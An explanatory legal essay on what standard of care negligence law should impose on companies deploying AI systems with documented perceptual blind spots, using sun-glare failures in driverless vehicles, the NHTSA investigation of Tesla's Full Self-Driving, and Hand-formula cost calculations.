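# What Standard of Care Should Govern Deploying AI with Known Perceptual Blind Spots

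## Negligence and the people who put AI to use

Some AI systems that see, hear or read scans fail in conditions that their makers have documented. Suppose a delivery company runs driverless vans that steer by camera. The company has received the maker's test results, which show that the vans often miss pedestrians when driving toward a low sun. It sends a van out at sunset anyway, and the van hits a woman on a crossing. The company could have kept its vans in the depot for the last hour of daylight, routed them along streets that do not face the sun, or put a human driver aboard. Each precaution would have cost money and, on most evenings, made no difference. Given what the tests showed, how much care did the company owe her?

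American and English courts would consider that question mainly under negligence law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for injuries they carelessly cause.

The van is invented, but very similar failures have happened on American roads. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla had begun moving from cameras plus radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine such crashes and estimates that 2.4 million cars carried the software. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras could no longer see properly or alerted the driver only just before impact. NHTSA wrote that the data "raise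 concerns" but did not find a defect, and moved the case to a deeper engineering analysis. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of July 2, demands that Tesla describe which low-visibility conditions the software cannot recognise and hand over everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us".

That investigation concerns defects in cars that human drivers were supposed to be supervising. The investigators suspect that those drivers may not have realised the software was performing poorly, an excuse the delivery company does not have.

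### The four elements

A person who sues in negligence has to prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. She has to show that each is more likely than not. Some lawyers split causation in two and count five elements (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The details vary among American states.

Duty is rarely hard to establish. American courts now tend to define it broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and a company that puts a van on a public street plainly owes that duty to the people crossing. Choi sees more room for argument when a developer offers a free AI service to the public and the person hurt is far removed from the developer, someone nobody could have had in mind at the time of release.

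Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of care that the duty requires. The test results matter most here because they let the woman start with a document that describes the danger and proof that the company had the document. Without them, she would have to find out for herself what was wrong with the van and then show that a careful company would have dealt with it.

Causation has two parts. The first is factual: whether she would have escaped injury if the company had taken the precaution she says it should have taken. A claim can fail on this point even where the carelessness is obvious, and the Tesla crashes suggest how. The day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects degraded vision. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had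 been running it. On those figures, a claimant whose only complaint was the lack of that update would probably lose in the other six, and would need to point to some other precaution, such as radar.

The second part, which American lawyers call proximate cause, excludes harm too remote or too unexpected to hold the defendant liable for. A company might argue that the AI made its own unpredictable choice and so broke the chain of causation. Choi finds this unpersuasive because whoever sends out a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for doing so, and only the general nature of the harm has to be foreseeable. The argument would fail in the van's case anyway, because almost exactly this accident was foreseeable from the tests.

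The last element of negligence is damage. Risky conduct alone gives nobody a claim, so a company could drive its vans into the low sun for a year and owe nothing in negligence if they caused no damage. The damage is usually bodily injury or harm to property, and courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss.

English law works in much the same way. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, lawyers and academics led by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The statement does not bind any court, and very few AI cases have reached one. But Whittaker, a member of the expert group that advised the drafters, reports in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that they saw no conceptual reason why negligence could not apply to AI.

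### The reasonable person

To decide whether the company breached its duty, a court compares its conduct with that of a hypothetical reasonable person, who takes prudent care in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so a professional racing driver and a teenager who passed the driving test last week must both meet it, and doing their best is no defence. Choi applies this standard to people who build AI models. Hobbyists and paid experts alike would have to know what a reasonably prudent modeller knows, and ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. They would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

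Reasonable care still depends heavily on context. Choi expects it to differ considerably between self-driving vehicles and language models, and would compare a person who cleans training data with others who do that job, not with someone who has a doctorate in machine learning. In a few settings, courts apply a different standard. They judge doctors by the customs of their profession, and they have traditionally required the utmost care from innkeepers and passenger carriers. Many courts and commentators doubt that "utmost" care differs from reasonable care in any usable way.

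The conduct to be judged here is that of the delivery company, acting through the people who read the tests and set the timetable. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) criticizes most writing on AI liability for looking at the machine instead, either treating it as a kind of person (so that perhaps nobody pays if it drives as well as a reasonable human) or examining it for defects like any other manufactured product. Choi argues that negligence should direct attention to the human work behind the system. English law leaves little choice, because an AI system has no legal personality. Whittaker explains that an employer can be liable for a careless employee who uses AI, but nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself. The alleged wrong is therefore the company's decision to send the van out, and the van's bad driving is evidence for that claim.

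In the United States, a jury usually decides whether the defendant breached the duty of care. For well-defined situations, a legislature or agency can set a rule in advance, as traffic laws do, and breaking that rule may itself prove the breach. In England, a judge sitting alone decides almost every negligence claim. Neither judge nor jury has a numerical threshold to apply, which is a weakness in software cases. Choi observes that reasonableness works well where a community agrees on its norms, but that long-running efforts to define reasonable software development have not produced agreement.

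### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to give the standard more structure is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of a barge, the Anna C, at a Manhattan pier. Six barges then broke loose, and a tanker's propeller holed the Anna C. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but it sank because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand, writing for the court, had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). A person who omits a precaution is negligent if B < PL,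 meaning that the burden of the precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

Hand offered the algebra tentatively, as something that "possibly" brought the idea into relief, and gave no figures. He went on to say, more usefully for the van, that the danger varies with place and time. It is greater when a storm threatens, or in a crowded harbour where tugs are constantly shifting the barges. He also allowed that the barge must not become the attendant's prison. The court therefore held only that, in those waters and in the bustle of wartime, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was some excuse. The risk from a perceptual blind spot varies in the same way. The van's P is low at noon and jumps for an hour or so before sunset, and a precaution confined to that hour has a much smaller B than one that runs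 all day. The actual numbers are harder to work out than the formula makes it look.

The case also illustrates causation. An attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking away, because the tug's men would have ignored any protest. The owner therefore recovered in full for the hole in the hull. But an attendant could have saved the barge from sinking. Because the owner had been careless with its own property, it recovered only two thirds of that part of the loss.

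### Product liability and strict liability

The woman's lawyer would also consider a claim against the van's maker. Product liability law covers injuries from defective products, and claims usually target the businesses that make and sell them. She might claim a design defect, arguing that a van on public roads should never have relied on cameras alone, or a failure to warn, if the maker knew about the problem with low sun and did not disclose it. In the invented case, the maker has a fair answer to the failure-to-warn claim because it handed over its test results, but it has no such ready answer to the design claim.

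Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, finds product liability promising because it concentrates on defects in the AI product. American product liability began as a way to compensate victims without asking whether the manufacturer was at fault, but Choi notes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of it. This brings it closer to negligence, so a trial over the van's design could address much the same questions as a trial over the maker's carelessness.

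It is also unclear whether an AI system is a product. Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that no American state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability for defective goods, but for now it covers AI only when it is built into a physical product. The Act therefore covers a van with built-in AI, but probably not a program that reads chest scans and is supplied purely as software. Whittaker adds that the Law Commission plans to review the Act.

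Strict liability means liability regardless of how much care the defendant took. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) gives the stock examples of dynamite users, lion tamers and the makers of faulty chainsaws. The 1987 Act also imposes strict liability, so the categories overlap. Outside such exceptions, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), English law leaves the loss with the person who suffered it unless somebody was at fault or a contract says otherwise. If the delivery company had taken every precaution that reasonable care required and the van had still hit the woman, she would get nothing from the company in negligence, but she would get compensation under strict liability. Whether strict liability should apply to AI is a long, separate debate. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), doubt that it has a single answer and would apply negligence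 to some AI harms, and product liability, strict liability or special legislation to others.

### Deployers and developers

The delivery company is a deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI system to use among people it may harm. The van's maker is a developer, which designs, trains and supplies the system. Claims against a deployer are usually for negligence, because a company that only uses vans has not put a defective product on the market. A developer can face claims in both negligence and product liability, at least where its system counts as a product.

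The English statement takes a similar approach. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application, which a van's driving system surely is. The maker of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. Where a system acts autonomously, the statement describes it as "highly likely" that the developer, the deployer or both would be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on "the capabilities and limitations of the AI in question", according to a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. If that is right, anyone who has read about a documented blind spot loses the most obvious defence, that the harm was unforeseeable.

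It also creates a bad incentive. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage the leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their systems. A maker that never tests its vans in low sun has no damaging report for a claimant's lawyer to find. Ignorance is a poor defence if a reasonable maker would have run the test, but the claimant must also prove that a reasonable maker would have done so.

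One company can be both developer and deployer. Waymo develops its own driving system and runs a robotaxi service with it. When such a company schedules a car for sunset, it cannot blame a supplier for hiding the test results, because it ran the tests. Yet it might be harder to hold liable under product liability law than an ordinary manufacturer. Ramakrishnan points out that this body of law will not cover many harms from systems that a developer uses internally and never sells or distributes. A robotaxi operator that keeps its vehicles and sells only rides could try a version of that argument, and injured people would then have to rely more on negligence claims. A private Tesla owner, by contrast, is a deployer who may never have seen a test result.

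### Two rival standards

This leaves open what reasonable care requires when a system cannot see something that an ordinary driver would. Under a capability-relative standard, a court would ask what a careful actor with the same limitations would have done. The delivery company would meet that standard if it ran its vans as a prudent operator would, given that they see badly in low sun, even if a human driver would have spotted the woman in time.

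Under a fixed standard, a court would expect the same performance from everyone, whatever their limitations. If a driver has to notice a woman on a crossing at sunset, the van has to detect her too, and the company could not use the weakness of its cameras as a defense.

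## What a perceptual blind spot is and when it counts as known

Both standards assume that someone can identify what the van fails to see. A perceptual blind spot is a condition, or a class of objects or people, for which a system's perception fails much more often than it does on average. A van that misses pedestrians equally often everywhere has no blind spot in this sense, even if it is unsafe.

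### How an average hides a blind spot

Suppose the delivery company's vans pass a million pedestrians a year, one in a hundred of them against a low sun. In ordinary light the vans miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. Against the sun they miss 1 in 20. To get the overall rate, multiply each rate by its share of the encounters and add the results:

(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

The vans therefore detect 99.94% of pedestrians. They miss about 600 people a year, 500 of whom are standing against the sun. If the company adds an evening round, so that 3% of encounters happen in low sun, the vans will miss about 1,600 people a year even though nothing about them has changed.

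Emergency brakes that react to pedestrians show the same pattern on real roads. They cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) research reported by Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication.

A claimant's lawyer can also abuse the definition by describing the circumstances too narrowly. If the circumstances are "a woman in a grey coat on this crossing at 5:42 p.m.", the van has encountered them once and failed once, a failure rate of 100%. A useful description has to cover enough encounters to give a meaningful failure rate, and somebody must have been able to use it before the accident.

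### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots begin in the sensor. A camera facing the sun may record a white patch in place of a pedestrian. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a driving model on 688 scenes, with glare of the same strength either over the hazard or elsewhere in the image. Without glare, the model's planned path led to a collision in 16.1% of scenes. Glare over the hazard raised that to 19.9%, or about 26 more scenes, while glare elsewhere left it at 15.7%. Severe glare that appeared suddenly raised it only to 16.6%, perhaps because the hazard was visible in earlier frames. "Sun glare" is therefore too loose a name for this blind spot, since the effect depended on whether the glare covered the hazard.

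Better software can sometimes make up for a weak sensor. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) describes a robot that completed every run at the lowest glare level but only 28.6% of runs in severe glare. The glare produced phantom obstacles, and emergency stops rose from 0.12 to 6.84 per ten metres. Software that discounted unreliable readings raised the success rate to 91.4%.

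Gaps in training data or labels are another source of blind spots. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading general-purpose models on 55 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0 on understanding medical images, ahead of the reference model's 81.5. On microscopy and pathology it scored only 23.8, though that was the best of the six, against 57.1 for a specialist model and 82.0 for humans. The models could often find a cell nucleus but not identify its type. A training gap is a plausible explanation, because the specialist's score shows that a machine can learn more from these images than the general models have. It remains an inference, because the benchmarks do not reveal what the models were trained on. A hospital that saw only the 86.0 might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model reads every kind of medical image well.

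A system may also do worse on people who are rare in its training data or look unlike most of it. Face recognition and pulse oximeters that work less well on darker skin are familiar examples, but clothing can matter too. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) examined emergency brakes for IIHS under different lighting and clothing conditions, and led IIHS to warn that reflective clothing may hide pedestrians from these systems. AAA, the American motoring association, then tested cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years at 25 mph, using a dummy that crossed in front of them. When the dummy wore the high-visibility clothing of roadside workers, the cars avoided a collision 95% of the time by day but had mixed results at night, according to Carrier Management (2025). Such tests identify a group at greater risk but not the cause,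 which could be too few roadside workers in the training data or the way reflective strips look to a camera under headlights.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also fail on some that an ordinary adult finds easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 such questions, including how many eggs three trays can hold. Three people had to answer each question correctly, working independently, before it was included. Eight models had three tries at each question and were scored as correct if any try was right. GPT-6 Astra came first with 65.6% overall. It scored 83.4% on fine-grained discrimination but only 27.5% on counting, where no other model did better.

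Those figures exaggerate everyday failure, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy. On the counting benchmarks that Rasheed and colleagues used, the same model scored 82.7, against 94.0 for humans. But three tries is generous, since a system that counts workers near a crane usually gets one.

Such results also go out of date quickly. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that in 2024, leading models such as GPT-4o did badly at counting overlapping circles. In *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual skills that children develop before language, the best model scored 49.7% and humans scored 94.1%. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reported 10.6% for the best model and 96.1% for humans on another set of visual tasks. These tests are too different to form a trend, but AAA's night tests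 of car braking show a clearer one. Cars avoided the dummy in ordinary clothing 0% of the time in 2019 and 60% in 2025, so a fleet manager still relying on the 2019 result would be wrong about newer cars.

The source of a blind spot affects who is likely to find it first. An engineer can predict trouble with low sun from how a camera works. The developer holds the training data, which a deployer usually cannot inspect. But the deployer knows what kinds of people its system will encounter. A company that sends vans past roadworks every night has a reason to ask about reflective jackets, while the developer may not. Probably nobody will know about the counting errors until somebody tests for them.

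### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and deliberate ignorance

The delivery company has actual knowledge of the problem with low sun because its staff received the test results. Without those results, it might still have constructive knowledge, meaning that it would have known about the problem if it had tested, read or asked with reasonable care. Either kind is normally enough for negligence, so a blind spot can count as known even if nobody at the company knew about it.

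How much testing is reasonable depends partly on how easily a test would reveal the problem. If the vans miss 1 pedestrian in 20 against the sun, a hundred test runs into low sun have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one miss. A hundred runs at noon, where the rate is 1 in 10,000, have about a 1% chance. A large blind spot therefore takes few tests to find if somebody tests the right conditions, and low sun is an obvious condition to test for cameras. But a company that completes a hundred sunset runs without a miss still cannot rule out a miss rate of almost 3%.

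Deliberate ignorance lies between actual and constructive knowledge. For example, a manager suspects that the vans cannot see into the sun and tells the engineers not to test at sunset, so that there is no report. The US Supreme Court set out a demanding version of this idea, often called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech Appliances v SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The court treated such a person as having actual knowledge. A manager who never thought about the sun would not meet this test, however careless that was, and the claimant would have to rely on constructive knowledge.

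Companies' own use of AI may extend what they ought to know. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that a board is on weaker ground in claiming ignorance of a fact that a search could reliably find in milliseconds than of one that archivists would need months to dig out. Avoiding an inexpensive search could even support a finding of wilful blindness. Perrier proposes a score for each way of finding a fact:

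score = (1 − error rate) ÷ (1 + search cost ÷ reference cost)

The company's best available score measures how well it knows the fact, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score passes a threshold. Suppose a search of the delivery company's files takes one minute and is wrong 5% of the time, and the reference time is an hour. The score is then about 0.93. If finding the report took 480 hours of reading with the same error rate, the score would be about 0.002.

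The direction of the argument seems right, but its precision seems false, because a court would have to choose the reference cost and the threshold, and those choices would decide most disputed cases. The score also works best for facts already in the company's files. It helps much less in deciding whether the company should have spent a week driving vans toward the setting sun to look for a blind spot.

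### Three hard cases

Suppose the maker's report reached the delivery company's engineers, who never mentioned it to the managers who set the timetable. Perrier describes two ways of attributing knowledge to a company. Under the identification doctrine, it knows what its "directing mind" knows, roughly its senior people. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can add together what different employees know. The choice between the two matters a great deal for corporate guilt, which is Perrier's subject, but less for a negligence claim. American courts generally attribute to an employer what employees learn in the course of their jobs. English courts are more selective, but the employer is still liable there if an engineer carelessly fails to report a danger. A company with no way to get such reports to the people who plan the rounds has arguably also been careless.

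It is harder to decide when a limit published by outsiders counts as known. Su and colleagues dated their counting results Friday, November 13, 2026. Suppose a warehouse uses GPT-6 Astra to check how many people are standing in a loading bay before a crane moves, and the model miscounts the following Monday. No court is likely to expect the warehouse to have read the paper by then. A year later, after trade journals and the supplier's own documents had covered the problem, ignorance would be much harder to excuse. Choi's view that a prudent modeller need not adopt cutting-edge research supports this, although adopting a new technique takes much more work than reading about a danger.

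How closely the test matches the use also matters. A model that miscounts eggs in trays may not miscount people in a loading bay, but the error is a good reason to check before relying on its count. I expect a company operating cranes would have to check sooner than a shop counting its stock.

A deployer can also know that a system has a certain type of limit without being able to predict when it will cause harm. *Hidden Hazards* suggests that nobody planning tonight's round can tell whether the glare will fall on a pedestrian or a wall. That uncertainty is no defence, since the general nature of the harm is still foreseeable. It does rule out some precautions, because the company cannot cancel only the trips that would have ended badly. But the type has to be narrow enough to act on. A deployer can do almost nothing with the common knowledge that AI systems sometimes make mistakes. If it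 knows that its vans miss pedestrians against a low sun, it can work out which hours and streets to worry about.

### What knowledge changes in law

A company with the test results in its files can't argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the danger was undiscoverable when it put the van on the road. It can still argue that every useful precaution cost too much for the risk it removed, that the precaution would not have saved this woman, or that she was partly to blame. Knowing about a risk does not by itself make it negligent to take it, just as drivers are not negligent merely because they know that brakes can fail.

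Knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages, which American courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. States word the test differently, but many ask whether the defendant consciously disregarded a serious danger, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. In *Grimshaw v Ford Motor Co* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire. Ford's crash tests had revealed the fuel tank's weakness, and inexpensive fixes were available. More recently, a Florida jury awarded punitive damages against Tesla in the *Benavides* case, over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software.

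The engineers' silence matters more for punitive damages. California allows these against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it, so a report that never left the engineering department might support compensation but not punitive damages. English courts rarely award punitive damages. Since *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), they have limited them to a few categories, one of which covers defendants who calculate that breaking the law will earn them more than they will have to pay.

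### Does liability reward not looking?

Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage AI developers from investigating risks. This concern applies equally to deployers, and the prospect of punitive damages strengthens it. The standard reply is the doctrine of constructive knowledge, under which a company that should have tested is liable as if it knew what testing would have shown.

The reply depends on how often injured people can prove what a reasonable test would have shown. Suppose the problem with low sun will cause $2 million of injuries, a test costs $100,000 and a complete fix costs $700,000. A company that tests and fixes the vans spends $800,000, while one that skips the test pays whatever share of the $2 million victims recover. Skipping the test is cheaper if that share is below 40%, and it is lowered by every victim who never sues, settles for little or cannot afford an expert.

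The reply looks strong for an obvious condition such as low sun, because a claimant should find it fairly easy to prove that a reasonable company would have thought of it. It is weaker for an obscure condition, such as a type of jacket that the vans miss only under certain street lamps, because this is harder to prove. Obscure blind spots are also the ones that most need somebody to look for them. Liability for deliberate ignorance helps only where a claimant can prove that the company suspected the blind spot.

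American evidence law generally bars a claimant from using repairs made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it. This rule does not cover test reports written before the accident, and extending it to them would deprive victims of their best evidence. Compulsory reporting to a regulator seems a better answer, because it leaves companies less freedom to avoid learning about a blind spot. The Tesla investigation shows how far reporting can limit that freedom.

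### Tesla's cameras and the reduced-visibility investigation

The fatal crash in NHTSA's file happened on November 28, 2023, on an Arizona highway. Johna Story, 71, had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving hit her at high speed, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. The case settled on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide in that lawsuit what Tesla knew.

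Cameras perform poorly in glare, fog and dust. Tesla very probably knew this by mid-2021, because when it began dropping radar it built a system to detect when camera visibility was degraded. That system could itself fail to detect the problem or warn the driver in time. NHTSA is investigating this second failure, and proof that Tesla knew about the cameras' limits does not automatically prove that it knew the detection system could fail.

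The strongest public evidence on the second is the update to the detection system, which Tesla began on June 28, 2024, seven months after the Arizona crash. For anyone hurt after that date, the update came before the injury and suggests that Tesla already thought the system needed improving. It is much weaker evidence of what Tesla knew in November 2023.

Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying relevant crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. In a separate inquiry into late crash reports, which NHTSA (2025) opened that August, Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla may also receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications. Gaps like these can explain why a company lacked actual knowledge,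 but they don't excuse the company if a reasonable carmaker would have closed them. A carmaker that had just removed a sensor had good reason to track how crashes varied with visibility.

The engineering analysis, EA26002, replaced the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on March 18, 2026. It covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer model years, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. A failure rate still can't be calculated from the nine crashes already in the file, because nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in poor visibility. In its July 2 letter, NHTSA requests information that would partly fill this gap. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the detection software. It also asks why Tesla changed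 the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

Tesla submitted "Radar Saves Us" to NHTSA during the preliminary evaluation, and NHTSA now wants the records behind it. NHTSA describes the document as apparently relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and its title is poor evidence of what it concludes. If it does discuss those limits, when it was written and who read it will matter as much as its findings.

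Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) recounts that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Electrek's editor that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk added that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the system less safe. The editor replied that such radars did exist. Whether radar resembles the radios missing from the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper* is a question about industry custom. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera signals, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. A year later, its executives said that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles and was still working with the regulator.

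Much of the rest is confidential. In August 2025, NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that Tesla had claimed confidentiality for an entire response, so no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) argued that releasing marked material on eight crash reports would cause the company substantial competitive harm. This secrecy limits what other deployers can be expected to know. A firm that runs a fleet of Teslas cannot see the internal tests, but it can read NHTSA's published summaries, which name glare, fog and airborne dust.

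Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026, no public version of Tesla's answer to that request had appeared, and NHTSA had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation.

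## How much precaution a known blind spot calls for

Proof that a deployer knew about a blind spot does not establish what precautions it should have taken. The Hand formula compares the burden of a precaution with the expected loss, PL, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its magnitude. The result can depend on whether P is the probability for an average trip or for a trip in the condition that causes the system to fail.

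### Average risk and conditional risk

Suppose a company runs driverless shuttles that make 1,000,000 trips a year, 4% of them in sun glare. Its records show one injury per 2,500 glare trips and one per 250,000 other trips. An injury costs $500,000 on average. The expected loss, PL, is therefore:

- Glare trip: $500,000 ÷ 2,500 = $200
- Other trip: $500,000 ÷ 250,000 = $2
- Average trip: (0.04 × $200) + (0.96 × $2) = $9.92

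Now suppose that a trip, after running costs, is worth a total of $60 to everyone who benefits from it. The burden of cancelling the trip is that lost $60. A company that compares this burden with the average of about $10 sends the shuttle out, while one that compares it with the $200 for glare trips keeps the shuttle in the depot.

The right comparison is with $200, because the company can cancel the glare trips and keep the rest. A good record on 960,000 other trips does not make a pedestrian with the sun behind them any safer. The Second Circuit took the same approach to the barge in its crowded harbour.

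The company can partly predict which trips will meet glare, because it can calculate the sun's position exactly and forecast cloud roughly. It can therefore use the expected loss on those trips instead of the average. Suppose its forecast flags all 40,000 glare trips and 40,000 harmless ones. The expected loss on a flagged trip is then $101, which still exceeds $60. The forecast would be worth following even if it flagged three times as many trips as met glare.

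The $60 should be estimated as carefully as the $200. It includes what passengers and other people gain from a trip, which is usually more than the fare. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to its rivals partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. An average can mislead here too, because a ride home from dialysis might be worth $300, and the company could keep that trip while cancelling the others. Some stranded passengers will also drive themselves in the same glare. If each of those drives causes $30 of expected harm, cancelling the shuttle trip it replaces reduces expected harm by $170 rather than $200.

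### Choosing between precautions

Setting those refinements aside, suppose the company has three options: suspend all glare trips, pay $3 million a year for an extra sensor that prevents 90% of the 16 glare injuries, or spend $50,000 a year on a warning that prevents 10% of them.

| Precaution | Injuries prevented a year | Loss avoided | Cost at $60 a trip | Net gain at $60 | Cost at $150 a trip | Net gain at $150 |
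|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 16 | $8.0m | $2.4m | $5.6m | $6.0m | $2.0m |
| Sensor | 14.4 | $7.2m | $3.0m | $4.2m | $3.0m | $4.2m |
| Warning | 1.6 | $0.8m | $0.05m | $0.75m | $0.05m | $0.75m |

Suspension is best if a trip is worth $60, but the sensor is best at $150 because it lets the company keep 40,000 valuable trips. The sensor becomes better than suspension when a trip is worth more than $95.

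All three precautions pass the Hand test at either price, so the test alone doesn't show which one a company should take. The warning prevents the most harm per dollar, $16, but leaves 14.4 injuries a year. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* places the efficient level of safety where the incremental benefit of more safety equals its incremental cost. Moving from the warning to the sensor costs another $2.95 million and avoids another $6.4 million of harm, so a company that stops at the warning is well short of that level.

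An injured person chooses which omission to sue over, so she would choose the missing sensor, and the company could not defend itself by saying it had put up a sign. This choice also helps her prove causation, because the sensor would have prevented nine in ten glare injuries and so probably hers. A claim over a missing warning would probably fail, because a warning prevents only one in ten.

The sensor still leaves 1.6 glare injuries a year. Each glare trip now carries an expected loss of $20, so at $150 a trip the company may reasonably keep running. It should probably also add the warning. If the warning prevents a tenth of the remaining injuries, it avoids $80,000 of harm at a cost of $50,000. The injuries that still occur are residual risk, and the company would have to pay for them only under strict liability.

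### Ranking the possible responses

When the costs of different responses are unknown or roughly equal, it is sensible to prefer those that do not depend on somebody noticing the danger in time. Safety engineers rank responses in a similar way.

Repair comes first, because it removes the blind spot and keeps the service running. Better software largely did this for the robot that struggled in severe glare. A software repair also costs little to copy to every vehicle, although the company has to check that it has not created a new blind spot. Added sensing comes next. It leaves the weakness in place but gives the system another way to detect what the camera misses.

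Restrictions, such as suspending trips during sun glare, reduce service but can begin immediately. They work best when the company can identify the condition without the sensor it disables. The Tesla investigation suggests that a timetable based on the sun's position is safer in this respect than relying on a camera to detect when glare has blinded it.

Human supervision is a weaker precaution because the supervisor has to notice the failure and react within seconds. A warning is usually the weakest, because it leaves the hazard in place and relies on someone else to avoid it, and a pedestrian may never receive it.

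Withdrawal removes all the risk and all the benefit. Ending the whole shuttle service would give up $60 million a year to avoid $9.92 million of harm. Withdrawal makes sense when the company cannot confine the blind spot, or when the blind spot covers most of the job. For example, if a laboratory bought a general-purpose model to identify cells on slides and found that it could not, restricting the model to tasks it could do would leave the laboratory with little use for it.

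The order is only a starting point, and if a trip is worth $60, the shuttle company should choose restriction over a sensor. The right precaution also depends on how long a sensor takes to fit. Suppose a trip is worth $150 and fitting the sensor takes six months. Running in glare during that time would produce 20,000 trips worth $3 million in total and eight injuries costing $4 million. The company should therefore suspend glare trips until the sensor is ready, even though it should not suspend them permanently.

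### What calls for more precaution

The risk of a more severe injury can call for more precaution even when the chance of an accident stays the same. Edward Paris, a garage hand for Stepney council in London, was almost blind in one eye. In May 1947 he was hammering a bolt loose from a vehicle when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him completely. Mechanics did not normally wear goggles for this work, and one witness had never seen it done in 37 years. The House of Lords nevertheless decided in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950) that the council should have given him goggles because it knew about his eye.

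The Court of Appeal had disagreed, holding that an employer had to consider whether a worker was more likely to have an accident, but not whether an accident would hurt him more. Even Lord Simonds, who would have ruled for the council, rejected that distinction. Just as glare raises P, this worker's greater vulnerability raised L, so the employer had to use the loss he would suffer rather than the loss to an average mechanic. A shuttle operator that knows its evening route passes a care home is in a similar position. If an injury there costs $1.5 million on average, the expected loss on a glare trip is $600, and even a trip worth $300 should not run.

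People need more protection from dangers they cannot guard against themselves, and less from those they can see, as *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020) illustrates. Phoebe Lewis was walking past a cricket match in Battersea Park when a ball hit her in the eye. A county court awarded her nearly £17,000 because the council had put up no warning. The High Court reversed the decision because the match was in plain view and any passer-by would expect the players to use a hard ball. A pedestrian can see a self-driving shuttle, but she cannot see that its camera has lost her in the glare, and she may step out because she expects it to stop.

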